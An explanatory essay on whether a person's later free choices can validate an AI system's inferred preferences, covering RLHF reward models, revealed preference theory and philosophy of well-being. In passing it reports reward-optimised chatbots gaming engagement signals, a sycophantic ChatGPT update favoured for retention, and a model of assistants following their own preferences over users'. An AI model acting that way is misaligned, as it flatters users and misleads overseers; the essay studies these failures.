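# Treating a Person's Later Free Choices as Ground Truth for AI Preference Learning

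## What it means to check an inferred preference against a later choice

Preference learning means estimating what a person prefers from their choices, ratings or words, so that an AI system can act on the estimate. Streaming services use it to rank films, and the companies behind chat assistants use it when they train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Scoring such an estimate requires a ground truth, which is a measurement treated as correct. Nobody can directly measure what a person wants. One proposal, the later-choice test, is to let the person choose freely at a later time, with more information and less pressure, and check the estimate against that choice.

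Suppose an assistant with access to a woman's messages and calendar infers that she wants to take a demanding evening course in statistics. She has complained about reports she cannot follow at work, and she has bookmarked two syllabuses. The assistant enrols her. A month later she may stay or leave, at no cost either way. As a procedure, the test has five steps:

1. Infer. The assistant records its estimate in advance, preferably as a probability: 73% that she prefers the course to free evenings.
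2. Act or predict. The assistant enrols her, or it merely files the forecast and leaves her alone.
3. Wait. She attends four classes and does the homework.
4. Offer a free choice. She can stay or go, and either answer is easy to give.
5. Score. Someone compares the forecast with what she did.

One woman's decision hardly tests a 73% forecast, since the forecast allows for both outcomes. If the forecast is accurate, about 73 of every hundred users who receive it should stay. Even a good match should be compared with a baseline. If most people stay in whatever course someone puts them in, an assistant can score well by forecasting "stay" for everybody without learning anything about their individual preferences. For the same reason, it matters whether the assistant enrolls her or only predicts her choice. Once it has enrolled her, her later decision starts from a situation that the assistant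 created.

### Where the 73% comes from

The best-known form of preference learning in current AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which is a model of human judgements that scores outputs. Then they have the language model generate answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards higher scores. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training sequence that also includes training on tasks whose answers a program can verify.

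A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The people who supply the data never see that number. They look at two answers and pick one, and the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects their picks to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options. If the assistant gives the course a score of 1.5 and free evenings a score of 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that she picks the course is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the option the person picked. In the course example, the penalty is 0.31 if she picks the course and 1.31 if she picks her evenings.

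Only the difference enters the formula. Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, so a high score does not mean that an option is good, and she might dislike both options. (Choices leave other things undetermined too, which the next section takes up.)

Developers commonly grade a reward model on comparisons held back from training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration and downstream behaviour, because the reward model is a proxy and not a measuring device. The held-back comparisons usually come from the same kind of annotator as the training data, following the same instructions. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" and notes that preferences drift during and after labelling. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) also object to standard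 RLHF because annotators may not want the same things as users.

The later-choice test could close both gaps because it returns to the same person after time has passed. It also covers some of what survey research treats as marks of a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four: the answer is stable over time, survives a change of wording, predicts what the person actually chooses, and fits the person's related attitudes. A later choice bears on stability and prediction, but it doesn't test whether the answer survives rewording or fits related attitudes.

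### What would make the choice unconstrained

An unconstrained choice is one that a person makes with real alternatives, relevant information, enough time and no pressure. No actual choice fully meets all these conditions, so choices are unconstrained only to a degree. Economists faced this problem well before AI developers did. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests. Much of their evidence on where the two differ concerns American workers' retirement savings, and much of it also applies to the evening course.

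Defaults are probably the largest problem. Beshears and colleagues report on four companies that switched their savings plans from opt-in to automatic enrolment. Six months after hiring, 25% to 43% of workers had joined under opt-in, against 86% to 96% under automatic enrolment. A system that forecast "wants to save" for every worker would have looked excellent under automatic enrolment and poor under opt-in, even though its forecasts were the same. Waiting does not reliably solve this. At one firm, two-thirds of the workers surveyed thought they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. The woman on the statistics course may likewise mean to leave and never get round to it. One remedy is an active decision, in which she has to tick "stay" or "leave". When a company asked new employees for such a decision within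 30 days, about 95% complied, and enrolment was between the opt-in and automatic levels.

Switching costs look similar from the outside but have a different source. Leaving may cost no money but still require an awkward letter to the tutor and a trip to return the textbooks. Small frictions like these can change what many people choose. When two firms let workers who had not joined the savings plan opt into a single ready-made package, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points, although every other option remained open.

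She may also have fewer alternatives than it seems. If a gentler course ran on Tuesdays and filled up during the month, her decision to stay shows at most that she prefers the demanding course to no course, so the assistant may pass the check even if it badly misjudged her preference.

A person's information improves with time, but a month may not be long enough. Four weeks into a course, she has seen the introductory material but not the exam. Beshears and colleagues cite credit-card data in which new account holders paid four times the fees of people with at least four years' experience. Paying a fee made a holder a third less likely to pay it again the next month. These holders learned from repeated, painful feedback, which a course taken once does not supply. A leaflet is a weak substitute for that feedback. A two-page survey explaining to workers that they were forgoing their employer's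 matching contributions did not lead them to join the plan.

She needs enough time to think, and her answer can also depend on when she is asked. Beshears and colleagues give the example of a person who counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. An investment takes 4 units of effort and returns 6 units of benefit one period later. Ahead of time, she halves both the effort and the benefit, so the balance is −2 + 3 = +1. At the moment of effort, she halves only the benefit, so the balance is −4 + 3 = −1. If she discounts this way, she will choose to stay in her Thursday class when asked on Sunday but to leave when asked at six on Thursday, so the test gives opposite results even though nobody coerced her on either day.

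Even slight social pressure can determine her choice. Her manager may know about the course, or her study group may rely on her notes. The question itself can also add pressure. Ghafouri and colleagues, drawing on survey research, note that people often answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Asking whether she would like to "keep up the great work" may encourage her to say yes.

Finally, the assistant itself may have influenced her decision to stay. Over the month, it may have praised her progress, cleared her Thursdays and stopped mentioning the choir she used to enjoy. This problem is large enough to discuss separately later.

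These conditions can also conflict. A longer wait gives her more experience of the course, but it also gives habit and the assistant's encouragement more time to influence her choice. Beshears and colleagues propose a similar test, "asymptotic choice", which gives more weight to what people choose after long experience. They limit this advice to stationary environments, which stay much the same while people learn. That description fits poorly when an assistant is rearranging a user's week. They also consider none of their six methods ideal and recommend using several together, which seems right here. A later choice is stronger evidence when the tester has recorded which conditions held, and when ratings or informed advice support the same conclusion.

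### Signals that pass for later choices

Studies and product teams use a variety of later signals, and some of them are barely choices at all.

| Later signal | In the course example | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a choice | She signs up for another course next term | Habit, or a certificate that requires two courses |
| Returning to a service | She opens the assistant again the next day | Any other use she has for the assistant |
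| Keeping or returning a purchase | She lets the refund date pass, or claims the refund | Forgetting the date, or a sudden need for money |
| Undoing an action | She cancels the enrolment or swaps it for an easier course | A new clash in her calendar |
| Giving a retrospective rating | She awards the course four stars when it ends | Politeness, or the mood of the last class |

Undoing an assistant's choice usually provides more information than leaving it in place, because undoing takes effort and goes against the default. An edit is more informative still, because it shows what the user wanted instead, which a rejection alone does not. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that suggests fragments of prompts and records whether the user accepts, rejects, replaces or revises each one. If a user swaps a demanding course for an easier one in the same subject, the assistant learns that the subject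 was right but the level was wrong.

Return visits reflect on the service as a whole and are only loosely linked to any particular inference. They are popular partly because they are easy to record. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a mental-health chatbot called Ash partly on whether users came back within days. They explain that a questionnaire on depressive symptoms is hard to administer at scale, while the system logs returns automatically. They also cite an association between engagement with Ash and improvement in symptoms, so the signal has some basis. But a user who got what she came for may have no reason to return. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign of usefulness, yet adds that less time in the product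 often means that it worked.

A retrospective rating is a stated preference, which a person reports in words or numbers. It does not count as a later choice, because she gives up nothing by awarding four stars. It can still carry information that behaviour lacks. A smoker may say she wants to quit when her purchases alone would suggest that she is content to smoke. Beshears and colleagues note that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41% had tried in the previous year and stopped for at least a day before starting again.

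### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who rely on later choices to check an inferred preference may be making any of three claims. The prediction claim is that later choices predict further choices. The values claim is that they show what a person values. The training claim is that developers can safely reward a system for bringing such choices about.

The prediction claim is the most modest, and anyone with enough data can test it without a theory of value. Han and colleagues at Meta found that a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of heart reactions on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in days 8 to 14. From a baseline of 50%, that would correspond to about 52% of users staying active. The correlation is real but small, and forecasts about individuals can be weaker still. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026)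 reports that personal information improved the predicted ranking of AI answers only a little on average when the record of a person's past judgements was short. The paper recommends judging a preference report by its intended use, since explaining what someone noticed in an answer is a different task from predicting that person's next choice.

The values claim requires more than accurate prediction. A smoker's next purchase is easy to predict, but the prediction doesn't show whether smoking is in the smoker's interests. The woman on the course may stay term after term because her employer demands the certificate, while wishing the whole time that she were at choir practice. To infer her interests from her choices, an observer must assume which choices reflect them, and data on choices cannot supply that assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024)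 goes further and disputes the premise that preferences adequately represent human values. If this is right, even a completely unconstrained choice would not fully capture what a person values.

The training claim is the riskiest of the three because a signal can stop being informative once a model is trained to raise it. Training favours whatever behaviour raises the measure. When Han and colleagues rewarded a model for predicted heart reactions, live reactions rose by up to 28%, but optimising harder for them produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Evidence from Ash is mixed on whether a later signal resists this better than a heart, which is an immediate reaction. In a live trial, the trained chatbot raised retention, the share of users who come back after days or weeks. But in simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that rewarding only the user's agreement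 achieved 95% of the predicted retention gain from their full mix of signals. Simulated users also wrote shorter messages under weightings of this kind. Signs of distress fell, which the researchers attributed to users disclosing less, not feeling better.

A similar conflict arose with real users at OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising New York Times reporting, describes trials before an April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model. One candidate version came out ahead because users returned more often, but the staff responsible for the model's tone judged it too sycophantic, or too eager to please. The returns were later behaviour, and nobody forced them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms that the company launched the update based on users' positive signals, despite some expert testers'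 doubts, and began withdrawing it three days later.

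## What choices can and cannot identify

The users who returned more often to a flattering version of ChatGPT chose to each time. Treating those choices as a sign of what they valued requires assumptions that economists have argued over since 1938, when Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild the theory of consumer demand on observable behaviour alone. He did so because most economists thought that nobody could measure utility, the value a person places on an option. His attempt grew into revealed preference theory.

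### What consistent choices allow an observer to conclude

Samuelson's central consistency requirement is that a person who picks one option when a second is available must not pick the second on another occasion when the first is available. Suppose a college offers statistics and choir, and the woman from the evening course picks statistics. The college then adds pottery, and she switches to choir. She has broken the rule, because statistics was still on offer. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the requirement to chains of choices. A person who picks statistics over choir, choir over pottery and pottery over statistics is consistent about each pair, but no ranking of the three courses fits all her choices.

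Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes the results that followed. Houthakker showed that anyone who meets these requirements behaves as if she were maximising a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. In 1967 Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite record of choices. Economists use these functions to predict what people will choose from unobserved menus.

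The numbers give only the order of her preferences. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for statistics, choir and pottery predict the same choices as scores of 100, 2 and 1, so the observer learns nothing about how much she would mind losing her first choice. The Bradley-Terry scores in a reward model measure how strongly people prefer one option to another, but only if we also assume that people pick an option more reliably the more they prefer it.

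Some economists go further and hold that a preference is just a pattern in choices. On that view, a later choice cannot be evidence of a preference because it is part of the preference. The later-choice test then checks only predictions, and the previous section's claim about values has no additional meaning.

### Why the observer needs to know aims and beliefs

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Amartya Sen argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. One of his examples is a dinner guest who wants an apple but is too polite to take the last one. She takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, but takes an apple when it holds two. By Samuelson's rule she has contradicted herself, because both an apple and nothing were available each time.

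An observer can remove the inconsistency by describing the options in more detail, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. But Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that if every circumstance counts as part of the option, each option appears in only one decision, and no choice can guide another. The observer therefore has to choose which circumstances to count, and this requires some idea of the guest's aims, which the observer was trying to infer.

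The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices reflect beliefs as well as preferences. In an example that Beck discusses, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An observer who concluded that she likes eating wasabi this way would predict her next meal badly. The same difficulty affects estimates that governments rely on of how much people value a longer life. Economists infer these from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method requires workers to weigh small changes in their risk of dying, which people do poorly.

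Hausman's point partly supports the later-choice test, because people correct some of their mistaken beliefs over time. Sam, for example, will not make the same mistake twice. But it also means that a changed choice need not reflect a changed preference. If the woman leaves her course when she learns that it carries no certificate, she may still want exactly what she wanted a month earlier.

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends revealed preference in economics, accepts that beliefs matter but holds that economists can still leave out motives. As Beck reports her proposal, a description of the options must fit what the chooser believes about them, as long as those beliefs are consistent with each other. It must also include any feature the chooser perceives whose presence or absence would change the choice. Thoma's example is a woman who drinks coffee on most days but tea before an important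 meeting. The meeting changes her choice, so the economist includes it in the description and doesn't need to ask whether she is nervous.

Beck replies that a feature changes the woman's choice because she cares about it, so applying Thoma's second condition already involves gathering information about her motives. The reply seems right, though it matters less for prediction than for values. A forecaster needs to know that meetings change which drink she chooses, but not why. Someone making a claim about her values does need to know why, because people also respond to features they would rather ignore. Suppose that a form arrives with "stay" already ticked, the woman notices, and the tick changes her answer. Under Thoma's second condition, the tick would become part of the option's description. The woman would then have a consistent preference for staying when "stay" is already ticked, and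 the observer could no longer say that the form misled her.

### Ranking options for someone who is inconsistent

Bernheim and Rangel separate features like the tick from the options. They describe a choice situation as a menu and an ancillary condition, a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but should not matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf. Typical examples are defaults, the order of a list and the time of choosing. To tell the two kinds of feature apart, they ask what happens when someone else makes the decision. If a planner picks a red or green car for a woman, the colour means the same as if she had picked it herself, but the car is no longer "chosen by her at midnight". An assistant that acts for a user is in the planner's position.

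They then replace the ordinary ranking with a more cautious one, written P*:

x P* y if, in every admitted situation where both x and y are available, she does not choose y.

Suppose that on nights before an early start, the woman can sleep, watch a new episode of a series or watch a repeat. Sometimes she decides at noon, by setting the television to switch itself off or play a programme, and sometimes she decides at midnight, using the remote control.

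| Available options | Her choice at noon | Her choice at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep, new episode | Sleep | New episode |
| Sleep, repeat | Sleep | Sleep |
| New episode, repeat | New episode | New episode |
| All three | Sleep | New episode |

If the analyst counts her choices at both noon and midnight, sleep and the new episode each rank above the repeat, because she never picks the repeat when either is available, but neither ranks above the other. Sleep ranks above the new episode if the analyst excludes midnight, and below it if the analyst excludes noon. Her behaviour is the same in all three analyses, so whether an assistant that switches off the television at midnight is serving her or overruling her depends on which hours the analyst counts.

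There are arguments for excluding either choice. At noon she is far enough from the temptation to think clearly, but she may be thinking too abstractly about how good the episode is, which she knows at midnight. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choice patterns alone cannot determine which choice to exclude. Asking her which one should count doesn't settle it either, because she has to answer at some particular time, and if she answers beforehand, she is as far from the temptation as she was at noon. Asking her which answer to trust raises the same problem again, with no natural stopping point.

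Bernheim and Rangel prefer to exclude a situation when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but we don't infer that they wanted to be hit. Their failure to notice the traffic is a reason to disregard the choice. By the same standard, the midnight choice is suspect if she thinks it is half past ten, but not merely because she enjoys the episode more than she expected. Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful about following whichever choice is more common. The count depends on how finely the analyst divides the conditions, and a rare condition may be the one in which she decides best.

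Admitting more situations can remove rankings from P* but can never add one. A later choice that agrees with the earlier ones therefore leaves the ranking unchanged, while one that disagrees creates a conflict. To resolve that conflict in favor of the later choice, the tester has to exclude the earlier one. The conditions for an unconstrained choice serve as a rule for deciding which choices to exclude. That rule may be a good one, but it has to be justified by something outside the record of choices.

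How much the analyst's exclusions matter depends on how often a person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* approaches the ordinary ranking as a person's choices approach those of a fully consistent chooser. For example, the exclusions hardly matter for someone who picks sleep at both hours.

### Separating what a person wants from the mistakes she makes

Excluding midnight amounts to treating the midnight choice as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could discover such mistakes from behaviour, given unlimited data. They describe a person as a pair. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation and so represents what she wants. A planner p turns that reward into behaviour, and it contains all her skill, bias and error. The observer sees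 only the resulting policy π, which specifies what she does in every situation:

π = p(R)

Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would always produce that policy from that reward function. The woman would behave the same way if she wanted to watch television at midnight and was good at getting what she wanted, if she wanted to sleep and was bad at resisting television, or if she wanted nothing at all and followed a fixed routine.

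She may even want the exact opposite of what she appears to want. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats every reward as if its sign were flipped, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Now give the reversed planner the reversed reward:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A person who skilfully pursues her goals and a person who skilfully defeats the opposite goals therefore behave identically in every possible situation.

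Preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit their data, does not rule out these alternatives. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. The reversed pair is only slightly longer than the original, since reversing it takes little more than two minus signs. The pair in which the woman wants nothing and follows a routine has one of the shortest descriptions, because any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and this one contains almost nothing else.

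They prove these results for programming languages in which such basic operations are short to write, and the results could fail in a contrived language. They also argue, but do not prove, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a strict preference for simplicity favours the wrong answer.

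More observation doesn't help, because the observer in these proofs already knows what the woman would do in every situation, including any free choice she might make next month. That later choice comes from the same planner and the same reward. The observer can use it to tell the two apart only by assuming something about how the planner works under the later conditions, such as that her errors are then rarer or have different causes.

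An observer's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about inertia. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the woman wants to stay on her course, and that she will stay 95% of the time if she does. If 10% of people who want to leave stay out of inertia, seeing her stay raises the probability that she wants to stay to 90%. If 90% of them stay, the probability rises only to 51%. Her choice to stay doesn't show which figure for inertia is right.

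The same applies to repeated choices. If inertia keeps 40% of reluctant students each time, one decision to stay gives a 70% probability that a student wants the course. A second decision raises it to 85% if the causes of error are independent on the two occasions. If whatever kept her there in the first month is certain to keep her there in the second, whether or not she wants the course, the probability remains 70%. A second choice is therefore better evidence when made under different pressures than under the same ones, even if the later conditions are no better.

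People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Their result still allows preference learning if someone supplies such assumptions. Reward models already include one through the Bradley-Terry formula, which treats errors as random and the better option as always more likely to be chosen. When people err systematically, as when smokers who are trying to quit keep buying cigarettes, a model with this assumption treats the errors as strong preferences.

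Evidence about how a person reached her decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and must call or fold against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand the two goals are exact opposites. She calls. If she judged from the cards that she would probably win, she wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confident manner that she would probably lose, she wants to flatter him. The call alone fits both goals, but an observer who knew her reasoning could tell which one she had. Interpreting a human brain's reasoning, however, is a hard problem in its own right.

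### Which feature of the option mattered

Even if a person never makes mistakes, her choice doesn't show which of an option's many features she chose it for. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, give the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain treatments. By coincidence, all of them are family doctors. An assistant could learn from these choices that the patient wants explanations, or it could learn to avoid specialists.

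Their benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between two AI agents. In one set, the user always picks the agent that avoids harm and writes formally over the agent that is fair and writes informally, so the value and the writing style predict her choices equally well. The test question swaps the styles, and the model must predict whether she will pick the harmless but informal agent or the fair but formal one. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value rather than the style. A model that relied on each cue equally often would score 0.5.

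The values came from two established lists, one of moral duties and one of social values such as tradition and security. Crowdworkers rated the surface features to confirm that people regard them as shallow. Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the average score was 0.30, so the models followed the surface feature 70% of the time. Every model scored below 0.5. Larger models scored slightly lower overall than smaller ones from the same families.

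Giving the models more examples made almost no difference, with scores of 0.31 for the shortest lists and 0.30 for the longest, as one should expect, since each new example repeats the coincidence. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.25, apparently because they then focused on the surface features. Telling them to follow the underlying value removed any doubt about the task, but the score rose only to 0.33. When the researchers named the values that the options embodied, the models matched them well, so their difficulty seems to have been working out which value lay behind a set of choices.

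The score of 0.30 doesn't mean that the models were wrong 70% of the time, because the examples in the standard version support both answers equally, and some users do care about writing style. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the perfect coincidence as a worst case that real data would rarely match. Their human volunteers predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them which value the user held, so this is not a human score on the same task. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

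The design suggests how to choose a useful later test. If the patient books another talkative family doctor next month, the assistant learns almost nothing, however free the choice was. A choice between a talkative specialist and a brusque family doctor would separate the two explanations. Likewise, a tester who wants to know why the woman stays on her statistics course should find out what else comes with it. If her best friend attends, the tester should offer her a choice between statistics without the friend and another course with the friend.

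### When the assistant makes the choice

An assistant with enough authority may choose the course itself, and then the record contains the assistant's choices instead of hers. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, asks when such a record shows whose preferences the assistant serves. His Luce Alignment Model supposes that the assistant sometimes follows the user's preferences and sometimes its own. The probability that it picks option x from a menu S is:

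ρ_AI(x, S) = α · u(x) / Σu + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σv

Here u contains the user's scores, v contains the assistant's own, and each sum is over all the options in S. The number α is compliance, the probability that the assistant defers to the user. Alignment, which is separate from compliance, is how similar u and v are. Each half of the formula is a Luce rule, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to menus of any size.

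Under a Luce rule, the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on the menu. A mixture of two different Luce rules generally breaks this pattern, which makes the mixture detectable. Suppose the user's scores for statistics, choir and pottery are 3, 2 and 1, the assistant's are 1, 2 and 3, and α is one half. Offered all three, the assistant picks each a third of the time, so statistics and choir have even odds. Without pottery, it picks statistics 7 times in 15 and choir 8 times in 15, a shift that neither set of scores could produce alone.

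In what Suleymanov calls the laboratory setting, the analyst also observes the user's own choices. The analyst can then calculate α in two steps. The first measures how far the assistant's odds shift between the full menu and the menu without pottery, by multiplying across the two menus:

Δ = (1/3 × 8/15) − (1/3 × 7/15) = 1/45

The second makes the same comparison across the two choosers, once with the assistant's choices from the full menu and the user's from the short one, and once the other way round. The user picks statistics and choir with probabilities 1/2 and 1/3 from the full menu, and 3/5 and 2/5 from the short one:

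Φ = (1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

Compliance is Δ/Φ, which gives one half, as it should. Subtracting the user's share from the assistant's choices then yields the assistant's own scores.

The method works whenever the assistant's choices differ from the user's. If the choices are identical, the assistant may share her preferences, or it may have quite different ones and defer to her completely. The data cannot distinguish these cases. A small drop in deference does little harm if the assistant shares her preferences but could do a lot if it has opposite ones.

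In the field setting, the analyst sees only the assistant's choices. If there are at least four options and the odds shift between menus, the analyst can recover two sets of scores in all but exceptional cases, but cannot tell which set is the user's and which is the assistant's. An assistant that complies 75% of the time produces the same data as one that complies 25% of the time with the two sets swapped. The analyst can therefore learn how far apart the two sets of preferences are, but not whose preferences the assistant mostly follows. If the odds never shift, the analyst cannot learn how far apart they are either.

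A record of the user's later free choices would settle the labels, but it would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suleymanov takes the user's scores directly from the user's choices, so any systematic error in those choices becomes part of u, and an assistant that copied the error would count as fully compliant.

The model also assumes that the user follows a single Luce rule, with one stable set of scores, but the woman who picks sleep at noon and television at midnight has two sets. Suppose an assistant copied the choices she would make at each hour, and the field data did not record the time of each choice. An analyst would find two conflicting sets of scores and might conclude that the assistant was serving her only part of the time, even though both sets were hers.

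## Why a later judgement might deserve authority, and why it might not

When a person's judgements conflict, as with sleep at noon and television at midnight, the later-choice test favours the later one. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. People know more about an option after they have lived with it.
2. The better informed a person's judgement about her own good is, the more authority it has.
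3. A free later choice expresses that judgement.

If all three are true, the woman's decision after a month of statistics is a better guide to what is good for her than anything she wanted beforehand. Philosophers and economists have disputed all three, mostly in debates about well-being and paternalism.

### What people learn by living with an option

In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines having no desire for pineapple although he would love it if he tried it. His indifference is poor evidence about whether eating pineapple would benefit him, and his attitude after one bite would be better evidence. A month of classes similarly gives the woman a better basis for her judgement, because she now knows how heavy the homework is and whether the reports at work have become easier to follow.

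But she spent the month on only one of the options, so she doesn't know what four weeks of choir practice would have been like. She may also misremember the option she tried. Peter Gardner, writing about education, observed that adults remember their schooldays too fondly and play down what they suffered. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, replies that people can be just as selective when they look ahead, agreeing to things without considering the drawbacks. He seems right that wishful thinking can distort both memory and prediction, but experiments would have to measure how large each error is.

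Hindsight helps most when nobody could have known the answer in advance. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, describes people who have become vampires and recommend it enthusiastically. When a human asks for details, they say she has to become a vampire to find out. Paul calls such an experience transformative because it teaches a person something she could not otherwise learn and changes what she cares about. Her everyday example is becoming a parent. According to *Transformative Experience*, Bykvist's (2015) review of her book, Paul concludes that such a choice is rational only if the person values discovering what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out well.

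Some decision theorists reply that people can estimate how much they would like an experience without knowing what it is like. If nine in ten new vampires rate their lives at 8 and the tenth at 2, the expected rating is 7.4, which a human can compare with her present 6. This addresses the lack of information well, but the ratings reflect what vampires value, and the human may not value the same things. The later self therefore has the greatest advantage in knowledge where her values may also have changed the most. A later judgement about an evening course is much safer to trust, since a month of statistics probably won't change what the woman cares about most.

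### Why better information might carry authority

Many philosophers define a person's good by what she would want if she were well informed. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how such definitions developed. The simplest view is that whatever a person desires is good for her, but she may want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Richard Brandt asked instead which desires would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. John Harsanyi appealed to the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind.

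These definitions can give the wrong answer when the person's ignorance is part of her situation. In an article for the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed version would want the uninformed one to want. Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's example in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, although clear liquids would help him and milk would not. A fully informed Lonnie would want his ill self to want clear liquids, so clear liquids are good for him. Philosophers call this informed self an ideal advisor.

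David Enoch objected that if a person's desires determine what is good for her, there is no reason to improve them first. People replace a watch's weak battery because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a weak battery would not matter. Sobel answers that information ensures that a person is responding to the option itself. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in varying orders. These steps help her react to each flavour and not to what she tasted before it, and they don't assume that one flavour is correct. In the same way, a month of classes ensures that the woman is reacting to the course and not to the syllabus.

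Connie Rosati raised a harder objection in 1995. An ideal advisor has to compare whole lives, such as one spent paying close attention to other people's feelings and one spent resolutely insensitive to them. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain kind of person, and nobody can be both kinds at once. In a review that shares the title of Rosati's paper, *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) explains that an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference. He thinks Rosati has shown only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, and he suggests limiting the advisor to what the person is capable of knowing.

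In 1994 Sobel considered an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and finally recovers all the memories together. He doubted that a remembered life would seem the way it did when the advisor lived it, or that the advisor would stay sane. crazy88 and a co-author propose simulating many informed versions of a person and letting them vote and trade. They want an AI system to learn roughly what people value, and they point out that a method for this can tolerate errors that would ruin a definition. The later-choice test can tolerate such errors too, because it only has to provide good evidence of what a person values.

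The woman in week five falls short of Railton's ideal advisor because she has experienced only one option and reasons no better than she did a month ago. The advisor also considers what she should have wanted when she enrolled, whereas she is deciding whether to carry on. That may be sensible even if enrolling was a mistake, because she has already bought the textbooks and got through the dull opening chapters.

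In one respect, though, the person's later self has more authority than an ideal advisor. Rosati also argued that a person might not care what her ideal advisor wants. Someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate wants her to. This objection has little force against a real later self who is a month older and has mostly the same tastes.

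### Gladness that gives no reason to choose

A later judgement can be well informed and reasonable but still a poor guide to the original decision. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she did. A fourteen-year-old could argue in the same way that she should have a baby now, because she would love the child and be glad that it existed. Harman accepts the argument about the paper but not the one about the baby.

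Both arguments seem to rely on a principle that she calls Reflection for Desires:

A person should prefer something now if she has good reason to expect that she will later prefer it, that this later preference will be reasonable, and that she will be at least as well placed to judge then as she is now.

A similar principle is plausible for beliefs. Beliefs are meant to be true, and the truth about a given matter stays the same, so a person can treat a well-placed later self as an expert. But the preferences that are reasonable for a person can change. The mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to be glad she had him, but at fourteen she has no child to love. As a mother, she can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, without wishing she had waited.

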